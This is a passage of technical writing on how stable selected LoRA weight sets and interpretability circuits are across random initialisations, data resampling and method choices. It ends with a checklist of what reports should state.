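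The factor 2/d has to stay in the formula when the ranking covers several modules. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Down takes 8,960 inputs and the other modules take 1,536. Ranking by ‖Gᵢ‖² alone would raise the squared scores of Down's rows almost sixfold relative to the rest.

For Ŝ, G is the average gradient over the examples. For F̂, the experimenter computes ‖Gᵢ‖² on each example and averages the results. The main difficulty is memory, because G is as large as W. Across the adapted matrices of Qwen2.5-1.5B, G has about 1.3 billion entries and takes about 5 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, compared with 83 megabytes for the gradient of B. Processing a few layers at a time reduces the memory needed. The experimenter could also estimate the row lengths of G by adding up the squared gradients in each row of B over repeated draws of A. At rank 32, a hundred draws estimate each squared length to within about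 2.5 per cent.

The row lengths also predict how many entries a fresh draw would keep. If A is normally distributed, each row's length gives the probability pᵢ that any one of its entries exceeds the cut-off. The expected overlap between two independent draws is then

expected overlap = Σ pᵢ² / Σ pᵢ

with both sums taken over all rows. This is the floor of the overlap curve, and it requires no draw of A at all. If the measured overlap between fresh draws differed much from it, either the cut-off varies between draws or there is an error in the code.

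The rotation from Zhu and colleagues' experiment provides another check. Rotating V mixes the rows of its G within each head, which changes individual row lengths but preserves the sum of their squares in each head. The matching rotation of O acts on its inputs and doesn't change its row lengths, so a change in O's row ranking would indicate a mistake.

Ranking rows by their scores in B won't show whether a matrix favours certain inputs, because A mixes all the inputs together and B has no entries for individual ones. This could be a problem for O. When Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs, the positions that changed most consistently formed bands along the inputs in O, but along the output neurons in Q, K and V.

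### Separating sources of variation in circuit discovery

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the data and the method separately in a related problem. They studied circuits in the usual sense, selecting connections between components such as attention heads rather than weights, so their figures aren't a standard for LoRA entries. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three language tasks, such as predicting a year later than the one in the prompt.

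When they changed only the data, the average Jaccard index between circuits was:

| Change to the data | Jaccard index |
|---|---:|
| Resampling the same examples with replacement | 0.561 |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Changing the method could have a much larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the index fell as low as 0.086 on the year task and 0.071 on a task about identifying a person in a sentence. These circuits are tiny, so one shared connection more or less changes the index a lot. Judging by the circuit sizes, 0.071 means that a circuit of nine connections and one of six shared a single connection.

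The figure of 0.086 reflects two changes to the method, one to the value that replaces a component's normal output during the test and one to how scores from different examples are combined. The reference circuit had 28 connections. Changing only the replacement value gave 16 connections and an index of 0.571, which is 16 divided by 28, so all 16 were in the reference circuit. Changing how the scores are combined as well gave ten connections, only three of which were in the reference circuit. Making the changes one at a time therefore shows that most of the disagreement comes from how the scores are combined.

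Méloux and colleagues also separated real variation from approximation error. For GPT-2 small, they measured the effect of each connection by direct intervention and with a faster gradient-based approximation. The standard deviation across inputs was about half the mean for the directly measured effects, but often exceeded the mean for the gradient-based estimates.

They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamplings of the data. Sehanobish and Lovering's sets from independent samples have a Jaccard index of about 0.90, which is above that threshold, but resampling the data doesn't test whether the sets would change with a new random draw of A.

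### What a report should state

To let readers judge how far a selected set depends on the initialisation, a report should state:

- how many independent draws of A, data samples and altered base models it used, which seed controlled each, and how much the results varied between pairs of scorings
- k, the rank and the total number of entries in B, with results for at least one smaller and one larger k
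- which score and which overlap metric it used, and whether the metric counts entries, rows or modules
- the matched chance level for that metric, and which counts the matching kept fixed
- the range of ε and the corresponding angles, whether the noise was scaled separately for each matrix, and the overlap for a completely fresh A
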